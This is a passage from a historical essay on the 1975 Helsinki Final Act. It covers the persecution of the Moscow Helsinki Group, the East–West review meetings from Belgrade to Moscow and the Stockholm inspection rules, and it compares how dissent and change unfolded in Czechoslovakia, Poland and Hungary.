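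Much of the evidence concerned whether the group's reports were true. A camp doctor testified that ill prisoners never had to work, but then admitted that the diagnoses in her medical records matched the facts in the group's report. Orlov asked the judge what then made the report slanderous, but got no answer. A poultry officer from the collective farm in Ilynka testified that the village had a bus service, to refute the claim that the authorities had isolated it.

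Orlov told the court that the group had found it more effective to approach the Soviet government through other governments than directly. The judge interrupted his defence speech repeatedly and then declared it finished. On 18 May she sentenced him to seven years in a strict-regime labour camp and five years of internal exile. This was the maximum under the first part of Article 70, as reproduced in A Chronicle of Current Events. The court also confiscated his typewriter. When he reached the Perm-35 camp in August, he told the administration that he was there as the group's observer as well as a prisoner, and he planned to raise the issue of food.

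### The cost to the monitors

By the end of 1978 the KGB had arrested three members of the Moscow group, six in Ukraine, three in Georgia, two in Armenia and one in Lithuania. The Lithuanian, Viktoras Petkus, was sentenced to ten years in prison and five in exile. Only the Georgian group stopped functioning at this stage. After the invasion of Afghanistan, Moscow had less goodwill in the West to lose, and the arrests spread. By the time the Madrid review meeting opened in November 1980, the KGB had arrested or exiled 44 members of the five groups, according to Time's *Soviet Union Killing the Spirit of Helsinki*.

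From August 1981 only three members of the Moscow group were still free: Sakharov's wife Yelena Bonner, the physicist Naum Meiman and the lawyer Sofia Kalistratova. On 6 September 1982 prosecutors charged Kalistratova, then 75, with defaming the Soviet system. The main evidence was 113 of the group's own reports. That day the three adopted a final document, reproduced in A Chronicle of Current Events' *MHG 195, Sept ’82* (1982), in which they said that pressure from the authorities had forced the group to stop its work. Alexeyeva, who had emigrated in 1977, later defended the decision, telling the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL that there would have been no group left anyway if the KGB had arrested its last members.

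The group's openness made its reports credible and its members easy to prosecute. They published their names and addresses, signed what they wrote, and kept signed complaints in flats that the KGB could search. Principle VII entitled them to act on their rights, but the signatory states had created no procedure to protect anyone who did so. A foreign government could protest against a trial, but it could not send a lawyer or stop it. Orlov had expected foreign governments to persuade the Soviet leadership to ease repression, and in 1984 Alexeyeva conceded that they had not. She thought the Soviet government preferred to lose prestige in the West rather than lose control over its own citizens.

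She also believed that repression would have been wider and harsher without Western opinion. Nobody can test that directly, but the KGB did make unusually few arrests in 1975 and 1976, when Moscow still hoped for détente. Foreign attention seems to have protected the monitors as long as the Soviet leadership expected something in return from the West.

In the summer of 1985, the CIA's *Soviet Dissent and Its Repression Since The 1975 Helsinki Accords* concluded that the Soviet authorities had "effectively repressed" open human-rights activity and nationalist dissent. The analysts thought Moscow had increased repression largely in response to the dissent that its signing of the accords had inspired. They saw little prospect that the human-rights movement would recover "under current conditions" and expected no significant easing from Gorbachev, who had just taken power.

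They were right about the state of the movement but wrong about Gorbachev. In October 1986 his government released Orlov from Siberian exile and sent him to the United States, as part of a deal that settled a spy scandal before a summit with President Reagan. But Anatoly Marchenko, a founder of the Moscow group, and the Ukrainian poet Vasyl Stus both died in prison after Gorbachev came to power. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet Human Rights Under Gorbachev*, 37 monitors were still in prison or exile some months after Orlov's release. The Moscow group resumed its work in 1989.

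On 29 August 1990 the RSFSR Supreme Court (1990), the highest court of the Russian republic, annulled Orlov's conviction. The judges applied Article 70 as it was worded at the time of his trial. They found some of his expressions "excessively harsh", but no evidence that he had intended to weaken the Soviet state. They also held that foreign radio stations' wide broadcasting of his writings did not prove his guilt. They concluded that he had criticized officials for failing to keep international agreements, and that this had not been a crime.

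## The review meetings from Belgrade to Moscow, 1977–1991

When the signatories met in Belgrade on 4 October 1977 to review how well they had kept the Final Act, Yuri Orlov had been in custody for eight months. His group had written many of its reports with this meeting in mind. The delegates had no power to release him but, unlike him, they could refuse the Soviet government things it wanted.

The Final Act guaranteed only one review meeting, the one in Belgrade, so its rules mattered. Delegates spent the summer negotiating them, and Fry (1993), in *The Helsinki Process*, regards the resulting Yellow Book as crucial for everything that followed. The meeting would first review how governments had carried out their promises and then consider new proposals. It could not end until everyone had agreed on a concluding document and on the date and place of another meeting. The Soviet side would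 have preferred to go straight to new proposals, which one American senator called an attempt to "escape forward". Under the Yellow Book, governments had to hear criticism of their records before the meeting considered their proposals, which then needed their critics' consent.

### A commission the White House did not want

Some of the most persistent critics worked for a new commission in Washington, set up to monitor compliance with the Final Act. Within weeks of the 1975 summit, Millicent Fenwick, a Republican congresswoman, visited Moscow with a congressional delegation and met Orlov and other dissidents. She proposed the commission on her return, and Senator Clifford Case sponsored the bill in the Senate.

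The administration opposed it, for reasons recorded in the White House's *Enrolled Bill S. 2679* (1976), a file of advice to President Ford. The State Department said it was already doing the work. The budget office warned that such a body, outside the president's control, "could become a forum for criticizing the actions of foreign governments". The Justice Department found it odd to set up a statutory body for a non-binding declaration while ignoring human-rights agreements with a firmer legal basis. But Congress overwhelmingly supported the bill, and both the State Department and the budget office advised Ford not to veto it.

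Ford signed the bill on 3 June 1976 without issuing a statement, as JTA's *NCSJ Welcomes Rights Monitors* reported. Spencer Oliver, the commission's first staff director, later recalled that Ford had let it become law without his signature, but the White House's *Notice to the Press* (1976) confirms that he signed it.

The Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, usually called the Helsinki Commission, had fifteen members at first, twelve of them from Congress. Congress gave it the power to summon witnesses and required the president to report to it twice a year on how the signatories were behaving (U.S. Congress 1976). Kissinger feared that members of Congress would publicly outvote his officials on foreign policy. Four months later Ford had still not appointed the three members from the executive branch, according to a letter in the Ford Library from the commission's chairman,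 Representative Dante Fascell.

The commission outlasted this resistance because Jimmy Carter, who became president in January 1977, had made human rights central to his foreign policy. His administration let the commission's staff join the American delegation to Belgrade, where their job was to raise awkward cases that diplomats might have dropped for the sake of good relations.

### Belgrade: six names and a short document

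Some Eastern governments made concessions before the meeting opened. Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union rose from an average of about 1,150 people a month in 1976 to about 1,800. Czechoslovakia announced an amnesty for people who had left after the 1968 invasion, and settled 13 of 20 outstanding cases of children separated from relatives in the United States. Fry infers from the timing that the governments wanted a better record to present, but has no documents to prove it.

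At the last minute Carter chose Arthur Goldberg, a former Supreme Court justice, to lead the delegation. Most Western diplomats avoided naming the governments they were criticizing. In the OSCE's *CSCE Testimonies* (2013), a collection of interviews with negotiators, Oliver recalls speeches about "a country north of here and east of there". Journalists told him that no editor would print a story about an unnamed country. Goldberg and his colleagues then named the countries, and during the meeting also named six individual victims of repression. Allied governments protested to Washington, fearing that the Soviet delegation would walk out.

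The Soviet ambassador, Yuli Vorontsov, hinted that the meeting might break up. Oliver had told Goldberg that this was a bluff, since Brezhnev had presented the Final Act to the Soviet public as a great achievement and could hardly abandon it. The Soviet delegates stayed. They called the criticism interference under Principle VI, but they also attacked unemployment and racial discrimination in the United States. By doing so they accepted in practice that one state could question another about how it treated its citizens. The Eastern states' complaint that the United States had not ratified the UN covenants on human rights also had some effect in Washington. Carter sent the covenants to the Senate, though it did not approve them before the next meeting.

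Delegations submitted more than 90 proposals at Belgrade and adopted none of them. The Soviet Union wanted talks on what it called military détente, including a treaty against the first use of nuclear weapons. NATO governments refused to set up a military working group without equal progress on human rights, and the Soviet delegation would not accept any mention of human rights in the concluding document. That short document, dated March 1978, recorded that the states had met and disagreed, and that they would meet again in Madrid in November 1980.

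Rudolf Bindschedler, the head of the Swiss delegation, rated the Belgrade meeting 1 per cent success and 99 per cent failure. Albert Sherer, a career diplomat whom Goldberg had displaced, thought the Americans could have defended the same principles without alienating their allies. Oliver called the meeting a triumph because it had produced a thorough review and a date for the next one, which was all he and his colleagues had wanted. For the prisoners, Bindschedler's verdict was closer to the truth, as a Moscow court sentenced Orlov ten weeks after the delegates went home. But at Madrid, Western delegations generally accepted the practice of naming victims, and by the Vienna meeting it had become routine.

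Goldberg also looked for support outside government. Oliver told the OSCE that Goldberg started the Helsinki Watch Committee in New York after the Belgrade meeting. Founded in 1978, it was an American counterpart to the monitoring groups in the East and later grew into Human Rights Watch. Its members could do the same work as Orlov's group without being imprisoned for it. Such private groups became a regular presence at the review meetings, and in Madrid about fifty American and European organizations held press conferences, seminars and demonstrations.

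### Madrid: a military conference in exchange for words

The Soviet leadership went to Madrid with a clearer aim. Yuri Dubinin, the Soviet ambassador to Spain, was instructed in writing to obtain a conference on military détente and disarmament in Europe, and to make Soviet consent to any further review meeting depend on how this one went. The rules at Belgrade had guaranteed a next meeting, but in Madrid the Western delegations gave up that guarantee and limited the review to six weeks to get the meeting started at all. The preparatory talks ran so late that delegates stopped the conference clock on 10 November 1980. The Spanish foreign minister opened the meeting without an agenda at 11:45 p.m. the next day.

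Both sides therefore had something to withhold. Moscow wanted the military conference, and most other governments wanted the reviews to continue.

France had proposed an alternative to the Soviet plan for a military conference, and in early 1981 President Reagan supported it. The Western version would deal first with confidence-building measures, which had to be verifiable, militarily significant and applicable as far east as the Ural mountains. Western governments had come to want a conference themselves, and this version suited them better than the Soviet one, but they still insisted that Moscow accept substantial human-rights commitments in the same concluding document in return.

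The negotiators were close to agreement in December 1981 when the Polish government imposed martial law. NATO delegations then refused to negotiate and sat in silence through drafting sessions. They wanted a long recess, which the Soviet side resisted. Oliver noticed that the consensus rule also applied to adjourning. At one plenary he objected to every proposed date for the next session, which kept the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Leonid Ilyichev, in his seat for hours while reporters waited outside. The following Monday the Soviet delegation agreed to an eight-month recess.

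Brezhnev died on 10 November 1982, just after the talks had resumed, and Yuri Andropov, the former KGB chairman, succeeded him. Adamishin, who by then ran the Foreign Ministry department responsible for Spain, writes in *The Final Act* that the meeting nearly collapsed. The American delegation seemed to him ready to end it with a bare statement that the parties had failed to agree, and he had the impression that Gromyko might accept this. Moscow would then have risked losing its military conference. Without telling Gromyko, Adamishin telephoned Anatoly Blatov, an aide to Andropov, who had not seen all the cables from Madrid. The next day Blatov called to say that the warning had worked, and Gromyko changed course.

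Adamishin gives no date for the call and is the only witness to it, but other evidence fits his story. On 1 July 1983 the Soviet delegation, with new instructions from Moscow, dropped its firm opposition to a meeting of experts on human contacts, which had been one of the last obstacles. Oliver credits Andropov's son Igor, a member of the delegation, with getting many of the references to human rights into the text. Although Adamishin and Oliver both describe events in which they played a flattering part, they agree that Andropov's circle wanted the review meeting to succeed. Andropov had spent the 1970s locking up people who quoted the Final Act, but he evidently thought the military conference was worth some more language about rights.

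The language was more specific than in 1975. Governments were to decide applications for marriage and family reunification within six months, keep fees moderate in relation to average monthly income, and tell rejected applicants that they could apply again. No one was to lose a job or a home for applying. After the suppression of the Polish trade union Solidarity, the states also promised to ensure that workers could freely form and join unions. The West obtained separate meetings on human rights, in Ottawa, and on human contacts, in Bern, but not a ban on radio jamming. Moscow got its military conference, and it agreed to another review meeting, in Vienna in 1986, only once the conference was secure.

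Soviet conduct worsened during the three years of the Madrid meeting. Arrests forced the Moscow Helsinki Group to close, and Jewish emigration fell by more than 90 percent. Fry judges that Soviet compliance had reached its lowest point since 1975. A week before the closing speeches, Soviet aircraft shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. At Madrid, linkage got Moscow to sign more promises even as its compliance fell.

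### Stockholm: inspectors who could not be refused

The military conference opened in Stockholm in January 1984. The Soviet delegation asked for broad pledges, such as a treaty against the use of force and a promise not to use nuclear weapons first. NATO asked for information, advance notice and inspection, which Eastern delegates called spying. The delegations argued about procedure for most of a year.

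Reagan offered a smaller trade, limited to security. The United States would discuss a pledge not to use force if the Soviet Union accepted concrete measures that gave the pledge some meaning. Moscow took up the offer only after Mikhail Gorbachev became leader in March 1985. His negotiators narrowed their demands, and in August 1986 they agreed to inspection from the air. The delegates finished in September, after stopping the clock once more.

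| | Final Act, 1975 | Stockholm document, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises that require notice | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Length of notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Soviet territory covered | Within 250 km of certain frontiers | Everything west of the Urals |
| Observers | If the host chooses to invite them | Host must invite them to exercises above 17,000 troops |
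| Very large exercises | No extra limits | Announced one year ahead above 40,000 troops, two years above 75,000 |
| Inspection | None | On the ground, from the air or both, with no right of refusal |

A state that suspected a breach could ask to inspect, and the other state had to admit its inspectors within 36 hours. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country. This was the first East–West agreement in which the Soviet Union allowed foreigners to verify military activity on its territory. In the late summer of 1987, American inspectors spent 48 hours at an exercise near Minsk and reported that it matched the Soviet notice. In October, Soviet inspectors visited exercises in Turkey and West Germany.

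Moscow had pushed for the Stockholm conference for years, but the outcome was closer to the Western agenda than to the Soviet one. The document also included the pledge against force, though Western delegates had it apply between allies, which meant it could be cited against another invasion like that of Czechoslovakia.

### Vienna: the offer of a conference in Moscow

By the time the third review meeting opened in Vienna in November 1986, Gorbachev's government had released Orlov and the poet Irina Ratushinskaya. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, then surprised the other delegations by offering to host a conference in Moscow on humanitarian co-operation, including human rights.

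His deputy Kovalev formally presented the proposal on 10 December, International Human Rights Day. Two days earlier the Moscow Helsinki monitor Anatoly Marchenko had died in prison. When Western delegates observed a moment of silence for him, the Soviet and Bulgarian delegations walked out. The following week Gorbachev telephoned Sakharov to say he could return from exile.

Western governments kept the proposal for a Moscow conference open because it gave them something to bargain with. Warren Zimmermann, the head of the US delegation, said that American consent would depend on the Soviet Union's overall human-rights performance and on free access for foreign journalists and private visitors to the country, the meeting and the public, as in Madrid. These conditions were looser than Jackson's demand for 60,000 visas a year, because they set no number and left Washington to judge when the Soviet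 Union had done enough.

The Soviet side also wanted to negotiate cuts in conventional forces, and suggested a first cut of 100,000 to 150,000 troops on each side. The American delegation said it would stay in Vienna until the result gave human rights and military security equal weight. Natan Shcharansky, whom Moscow had released in February 1986 after nine years in prison, had urged Congress to go further and block progress on every subject until Basket III advanced.

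Progress was uneven. By March 1988 the Soviet authorities had released about 300 political prisoners but still held a similar number, including 13 Helsinki monitors. Soviet negotiators had obstructed an Austrian and Swiss draft on humanitarian questions with more than 200 amendments, and Zimmermann complained that they were as reluctant to change position as they had been under Brezhnev. In May the neutral states offered a full draft that favoured the West on most points, and on 5 August the Soviet delegation accepted it as a compromise. Moscow also stopped all jamming of foreign radio stations in 1988, having refused at Madrid even to discuss a ban on jamming in the final text.

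The concluding document of January 1989 committed governments to allow normal reception of foreign broadcasts, respect the rights of people who monitored the Helsinki promises, and meet time limits on family cases. Romania did not block consensus, but it declared that it would not carry out provisions it had objected to. The Canadian ambassador replied that every provision applied equally to every state.

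The document also created a procedure for raising human-rights cases between review meetings, which could be years apart. Any state could ask another for information about a case, and the other had to respond. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the first state could request a meeting between the two governments. It could also inform all the other participants and bring the case before the next conference. A government could still answer evasively, but it could no longer refuse to answer on the ground that the case was its own affair.

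The states agreed to hold three conferences on what they now called the human dimension, in Paris in 1989, Copenhagen in 1990 and Moscow in 1991. Because the Moscow conference came last, Western governments had another two and a half years in which they could threaten to stay away from it.

### What Gorbachev wanted for himself

The bargaining explains the Vienna text better than it explains the prisoner releases. Western delegations had used much the same methods at Madrid, offering something Moscow badly wanted, but the number of prisoners had risen. The main difference at Vienna was the Soviet leader. Adamishin, who became deputy foreign minister in 1986 with responsibility for human rights, insists that the reforms were "our own initiative" and needed no push from outside. He writes that Gorbachev and his advisers wanted a state based on law and an end to practices such as jamming, which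 was shameful and expensive.

Oliver's evidence supports him on the timing. In the spring of 1986, months before the Vienna meeting, he and Fascell spent four and a half hours with Gorbachev in the Kremlin. Gorbachev spoke of elections and a market economy, and Oliver reported to Congress that if Gorbachev did all he said, it would end communism in the Soviet Union. Gorbachev was already planning such changes, so he did not need Zimmermann to suggest them.

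But Adamishin also lists the end of jamming among the concessions that helped the Vienna meeting succeed, which implies that someone had asked for it. His American counterpart, Richard Schifter, thought their talks on human rights had decided the outcome. Even in early 1988, three years after Gorbachev took power, his diplomats were still resisting detailed commitments. Western pressure probably did most to determine which promises the Soviet government put in writing, and when.

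Gorbachev's aims also changed what the West could withhold. Brezhnev would have had little use for a human-rights conference in Moscow, but for Gorbachev it would be international recognition that his country had changed. Such recognition mattered more to him as he staked more on reform, so a Western refusal to attend would hurt.

In late 1989 Gorbachev called for an early summit of CSCE leaders to discuss Europe's future. The Bush administration agreed on condition that a treaty on conventional forces was ready to sign. It used Gorbachev's wish for a summit to obtain arms cuts, as the West had used Brezhnev's in 1975 to obtain promises about family visits. On 19 November 1990, the first day of the Paris summit, 22 states signed the treaty, which limited NATO and the Warsaw Pact to 20,000 tanks each.

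### Moscow, 1991

The human-rights conference opened in Moscow in September 1991, three weeks after hard-line Soviet officials tried and failed to overthrow Gorbachev. Little was left to bargain over, because the Soviet government needed Western goodwill more than ever and the men most likely to object to the text were under arrest.

The states declared "categorically and irrevocably" that their human-rights commitments were matters of "direct and legitimate concern" to all of them and, as Bond quotes the declaration, "do not belong exclusively to the internal affairs of the state concerned". This settled, on paper, Vorontsov and Goldberg's argument in Belgrade over Principles VI and VII. The states also agreed that a group of them could appoint an expert to investigate a particularly serious threat to human rights in another state, even if that state objected, which was a rare exception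 to the consensus rule.

The Soviet Union dissolved less than three months later. Russia took over its seat and its commitments, and under Vladimir Putin it again called such criticism interference.

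## How much the human-rights promises changed in Eastern Europe

By the time the CSCE met in Moscow in September 1991, one-party rule had ended in every country that had signed the Final Act as a Soviet ally. The human-rights promises may have helped to end it, but the outcome alone doesn't show that they did. Czechoslovakia, Poland and Hungary signed the same text on the same day, yet the people who invoked it had very different experiences in each country.

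### Czechoslovakia

In December 1976 about ten people in Prague began collecting signatures for a statement on human rights. The playwright Václav Havel and the writer Pavel Kohout had drafted it, partly in response to the arrest of a rock band, the Plastic People of the Universe. According to documents published by the National Security Archive (2007), the organizers dated their drafts ten days late to mislead the police and left no copy with anyone who signed. On 6 January 1977 the police surrounded the car in which Havel and two friends were taking the statement to the Federal Assembly, and seized all the papers. But a German journalist had already arranged for newspapers in four Western countries to report the statement the next day.

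The statement was called Charter 77, and the first published list of signatories had 242 names, according to *Signatures*, a page by Libri prohibiti, a Prague library of banned literature. RFE/RL's *Text of Charter 77* (1997), which gives the full text, relies much less on the Final Act than the Charter's reputation suggests. The signatories cite eleven articles of the two UN covenants on human rights and explain how the government breaks them. They mention Helsinki three times but quote no clause of the Final Act.

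The Charter 77 signatories had good reason to prefer the covenants, which were binding treaties. The Federal Assembly had ratified them in November 1975, as the Charter's three spokesmen reminded it in their covering letter (Patočka, Havel and Hájek (1977)), and the government had published them in its official collection of laws. The Helsinki Final Act was more useful for publicity, and the signatories explained that they had named the Charter after the year of the Belgrade meeting that would review it.

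The party newspaper warned dissidents that anyone who tried to block "the train of history" would lose their legs. By April the police had interrogated 251 people. One of the spokesmen, the philosopher Jan Patočka, died in March after a long interrogation. The party leadership decided that nobody should face charges merely for signing, so prosecutors looked for other grounds. In October 1979 a court sentenced six signatories, including Havel, to between two and five years for subversion. The secret police also bullied signatories into emigrating. The authorities got well-known actors and singers to sign a counter-declaration, later nicknamed the Anticharter.

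The Charter survived these measures, but they kept it small. Only one of the first published signatories withdrew, and 1,883 people had publicly signed by November 1989, according to JSNS's *Moderní československé dějiny* (*Modern Czechoslovak History*), a Czech teaching resource. That was about one inhabitant in 8,000. The Slovak Spectator (2017) puts the number of signatories from Slovakia, which had about a third of the population, at several dozen. In 1979 US State Department analysts called the movement's prospects "bleak" because the regime had every means of coercion and the Charter had little support outside the intelligentsia.

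The analysts were right for ten years, but in November 1989 hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated, and the communist leadership gave up power within weeks. The Charter had not brought out the crowds, but its members could negotiate for them at once because they were well known and had experience of working together across political differences. Havel became president on 29 December.

### Poland

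Polish intellectuals invoked Helsinki before the Czechs did. In December 1975, 59 of them cited the conference in a protest against planned changes to the constitution. In September 1976, after the government had crushed strikes over food prices, a group of intellectuals took a more important step and founded the Workers' Defence Committee (KOR, from its Polish initials) to give legal and financial help to workers who had lost their jobs or gone to prison. KOR began by helping workers who had probably never read the Final Act, and only later set up a commission to monitor the Helsinki promises.

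This link between intellectuals and workers had no equivalent in Prague. Poland also had a Catholic Church that the state had never managed to control, and in October 1978 a Pole became pope, as John Paul II. When he visited in June 1979, millions of Poles gathered in public without the party's direction.

In August 1980 strikers at the Gdańsk shipyard made 21 demands. The first, for free trade unions, was based on Convention 87 of the International Labour Organization, which Poland had ratified. Like the Charter, the demand relied on the document that best fitted its case. The resulting union, Solidarity, soon had almost ten million members in a country of about 36 million. In September 1981 KOR dissolved itself because Solidarity had made it unnecessary.

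Détente did help the Polish opposition in other ways. Daniel Fried, a former US ambassador to Poland, writes in the Atlantic Council's *Fifty years later, the Helsinki process stands as a turning point* that Western journalists, students and diplomats could meet dissidents much more easily in the 1970s, especially in Poland. American embassies in the region began assigning a diplomat to keep in touch with independent thinkers. Fried believes the Final Act may have sped up the trends that ended communist rule, though he doesn't think it was the cause.

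On 13 December 1981 the Polish government imposed martial law. A British minister told Parliament that Poland's observance of the Final Act had been improving until then (Hansard 1982). The authorities interned thousands of people. They investigated seven Solidarity leaders and five former KOR members on charges of seeking the violent overthrow of the system, according to a submission circulated by the United Nations (1983). A Polish Helsinki committee recorded what was happening in a 325-page report, published in New York as Helsinki Watch's *Poland under martial law* (1983).

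The Polish government banned Solidarity but could not persuade the population to accept the ban, and it could not repair the economy without Solidarity. By 1981 it owed Western creditors more than $20 billion. The United States had imposed sanctions after martial law and would not lift them until the government freed its political prisoners. In September 1986 the government released nearly all of those it still held, and President Reagan lifted the remaining sanctions five months later. After new strikes in 1988, the Communist party negotiated with Solidarity and then lost the partly free election of June 1989.

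### Hungary

Hungary's government was the most relaxed of the three about travel, and it faced the smallest opposition. In 1968 it had made visas easier for Austrians to get, and by 1971 it had removed the mines from the Austrian border. Bencsik's article in *CSCE, Helsinki* (2025), an issue of the Hungarian state-security archives' quarterly Betekintő, describes how travel continued to get easier after 1975. Austria paid for improvements to Hungary's tourist industry, and in return the two countries opened a fifth border crossing in 1976 and agreed on visa-free travel in 1978. Hungarians could not travel west more often mainly because the state had too little hard currency to give them.

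Hungarian officials saw the Final Act as both a danger and an opportunity. *Unintentional Effect* (2020), an article by the Budapest archive Blinken OSA, describes an Interior Ministry plan in which officials warned that the "Imperialists" would use the freer movement of people and ideas for hostile purposes. Government instructions also proposed using the Final Act to press for the closure of Radio Free Europe. The journal Médiakutató reports that, in debates abroad, Hungarian diplomats won support from countries in both blocs for promoting the culture of small languages and exchanging television programmes.

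Opposition in Hungary began very small. In January 1977, 34 Hungarians signed a two-sentence declaration of solidarity with Charter 77 and sent it to *Le Monde*. The philosopher János Kis later said that Hungary's typewritten underground press grew out of this declaration. In 1985 Budapest hosted an official CSCE meeting on culture, and human-rights groups planned an unofficial one beside it, with guests such as the American writer Susan Sontag. The authorities banned the unofficial meeting at the last moment, so the participants met in private flats. Hungarians founded a Helsinki committee only in May 1989, when the government was already dismantling the border fence.

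| | Czechoslovakia | Poland | Hungary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the opposition | 1,883 published Charter signatories by 1989 | Almost 10 million Solidarity members by 1981 | 34 signatures for the Charter in 1977 |
| Main legal text cited | UN covenants | ILO Convention 87, in the 1980 strikes | Human rights in general |
| Western debt | Low | High | High |
| Government's response | Interrogation, prison, pressure to emigrate | Martial law, later negotiations | Mild harassment, freer travel |
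| End of one-party rule | Mass protests in late 1989 | Negotiations and an election in 1989 | Negotiations in 1989, election in 1990 |

The Helsinki promises were probably not the main cause of change. If they had been, Czechoslovakia should have moved early, because its opposition was the most closely identified with them, but it changed after Poland and Hungary. Both of those countries had large debts and leaders who had come to think they needed the public's co-operation for economic reform.

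### What debt could buy

East Germany is the clearest example of creditors' leverage. In 1983 the West German government arranged a loan of a billion marks for East Germany, which was close to insolvency. The contract did not mention borders, and West Germany paid without any guarantee. East Germany nevertheless removed the automatic shooting devices from the inner German border by November 1984 and harassed Western visitors less. That year it let a further 40,000 people emigrate, after would-be emigrants had taken refuge in Western embassies, but it refused to lower the age at which its citizens could travel west.

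Bencsik concludes from such cases that governments could suppress the protests that followed Helsinki fairly easily unless they were in debt and needed new loans. He adds that almost all the concessions creditors obtained concerned travel and emigration, the subjects of Basket III, whereas dissidents mostly appealed to Principle VII. He bases this conclusion about the whole Soviet bloc mainly on other historians' published studies. His evidence for Hungary itself is weaker. The government introduced a passport valid for every country after receiving a billion-mark loan from West Germany in 1987, but he found no proof that the two were connected.

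Romania supports the argument as the opposite case. Its leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, repaid the country's foreign debt by imposing severe hardship on the population, and he remained one of the most repressive rulers in Europe until his overthrow. Czechoslovakia, which had borrowed little, was also repressive.

Other evidence fits less well. Poland was deep in debt when it imposed martial law, so debt did not prevent repression, although it made repression expensive to keep up. The releases of 1986 show that economic pressure could free political prisoners as well as open borders. The historian Douglas Selvage, whose work Bencsik summarizes, thinks that the need for Western money began to produce concessions in 1982, including freer emigration from the Soviet Union. But fewer than 3,000 Soviet Jews left each year from 1982 to 1986, which contradicts his claim about emigration.

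It is also unclear how much of this leverage came from the Final Act. Csaba Békés, a Hungarian historian, argues that Basket II, on economic co-operation, had much greater consequences than Basket III because it led to dependence and debt. But Basket II provided no loans. Banks had plenty to lend after the oil-price rise of 1973, and communist governments wanted to borrow. West Germany had been paying East Germany to release political prisoners since the early 1960s, so the idea of exchanging money for people predated the Final Act. At most, the Final Act gave lenders an agreed list of things to ask for and let borrowers say they were keeping their own promises when they made concessions for money.

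### Soviet troops stayed in their barracks

All these governments had ultimately depended on the Soviet army, which had rescued communist rule in Hungary in 1956 and ended the Czechoslovak reforms in 1968. In 1989 Gorbachev refused to use it. If he had, neither Polish debts nor Czech crowds would have been enough to end communist rule. The Chinese government showed on 4 June 1989, the day of the Polish election, that a communist party could still keep power if it was willing to shoot protesters.

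Morgan credits the Final Act with some influence here. In a passage quoted by Sempa, he writes that Gorbachev's commitments to renounce force and to respect each people's right to choose its own system brought Soviet policy "into line with the Final Act". Gorbachev's promises certainly matched the Act, since Principle VI also covers allies. Kovalev and Adamishin were also in senior posts by then.

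But Gorbachev's policy could match the Final Act without resulting from it. Brezhnev had signed the Act, yet he still threatened Poland in 1980 and 1981. Gorbachev also had practical reasons for restraint. An invasion would have ended the arms talks and the Western credits his reforms depended on, and left Moscow to support another bankrupt ally. His government didn't observe the principle consistently at home either, where Soviet troops killed fourteen people in Vilnius in January 1991. The Final Act may have made restraint easier to defend in Moscow, but it is hard to show it did more.

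### The historians' dispute

Daniel Thomas's *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) gives the strongest account of the Final Act's influence. He argues that the human-rights norms accepted in 1975 encouraged people to form opposition groups, and that these groups and their Western supporters then held communist governments to their commitments. His evidence is that monitoring groups appeared within two years of the signing, named themselves after Helsinki, and quoted the Final Act to their governments.

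This is convincing evidence that the Final Act changed how people protested, but weaker evidence that they would otherwise have kept quiet. Robert Brier, another historian Bencsik discusses, points out that dissident movements existed before Helsinki and thinks they played almost no part in the fall of communism. The Soviet case supports him, since the KGB had closed the Moscow monitors' group by 1982. His judgement is much harder to apply to Poland, where former members of KOR advised Solidarity and later took part in the negotiations.

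Sarah Snyder's *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War* (2011) documents the networks that linked dissidents with Western supporters, as Pap notes in a survey of the literature in *Deal-makers, Human Rights Activists, and the Everyday Politics of the Helsinki Process* (2025). Snyder uses the papers of private groups as well as government records, so she can trace how a complaint from a Moscow flat reached Congress and then a review meeting. This answers part of Brier's objection, since a movement that was crushed at home could still affect what foreign diplomats demanded. Showing that those demands also changed Soviet policy requires evidence from inside the Kremlin, and Gorbachev's own plans are a rival explanation for the changes.

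Morgan puts more weight on legitimacy. In his account, governments on both sides had lost public confidence by the late 1960s and hoped that an agreement on Europe's future would restore it. The communist leaders therefore staked some of their authority on a document whose standards they did not meet. The diplomatic archives he relies on are very good evidence of what governments hoped to gain, but they are less useful for finding out whether, say, Polish shipyard workers thought less of their government because of what it had signed in Helsinki.

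Samuel Moyn, in *The Last Utopia* (2010), doubts that agreements explain the rise of human rights at all. He argues that human rights became a popular cause in the 1970s because people had lost faith in more ambitious political programmes, including reformed socialism after the invasion of Czechoslovakia. He draws on the writings of activists and intellectuals, and on how often newspapers used the phrase "human rights", which rose steeply in 1977. Charter 77 fits his argument well, because Zdeněk Mlynář, a party secretary during the reforms of 1968, collected more than a hundred of its first signatures from former Communists. On this view, people were already looking for such a language when the Final Act arrived. But the Final Act could still matter, since people who wanted to speak of human rights gained something from their rulers having signed it.

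Selvage's evidence is the most direct, because he worked from the files of the Warsaw Pact's security services. According to Pap, he found that the services had crushed organized dissent across most of the bloc by 1980–82 but could not destroy the network of supporters abroad. Their own governments, which needed Western money and arms-control agreements, restrained them. In the same collection of essays, Oliver Bange found that the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, regarded Gorbachev's human-rights concessions as a "sell-out" of security at home in exchange for military security. The Stasi had every reason to dislike those concessions, but its complaint shows that it thought the promises had consequences.

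Sempa, a critic of Morgan's book, credits military and economic competition: Reagan's arms build-up, American aid to anti-communist forces, and pressure on Soviet oil income. These raised the cost of the Cold War for Moscow, but they do not explain why Gorbachev responded by allowing elections when Andropov, under similar pressure, had tightened control.

Reynolds (2020) argues in *The Price of Illusion and the Power of Meaning* that historians have focused too much on Basket III, and that Western acceptance of the borders endangered Soviet control instead of securing it. In Poland, for example, communists had told people for decades that only the Soviet army protected the country's western border against Germany. Once West Germany had accepted that border, Poles had less reason to put up with Soviet protection. West Germany's 1970 treaty with Poland had already had most of this effect, so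 the Final Act again deserves only part of the credit.

These accounts conflict less than their authors sometimes suggest, because they explain different things. Thomas and Snyder explain persuasively why opponents of communist rule in so many countries made similar demands and found allies abroad. Debt and Soviet restraint better explain why governments gave way when they did.

### What happens when repressive states sign treaties

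The collapse of communism in Eastern Europe is a single case, so it cannot settle whether human-rights promises generally work. Political scientists have therefore studied UN treaties, such as the covenant on civil and political rights and the Convention against Torture, across many countries. Unlike the Final Act, these treaties are legally binding, but their enforcement is also very weak.

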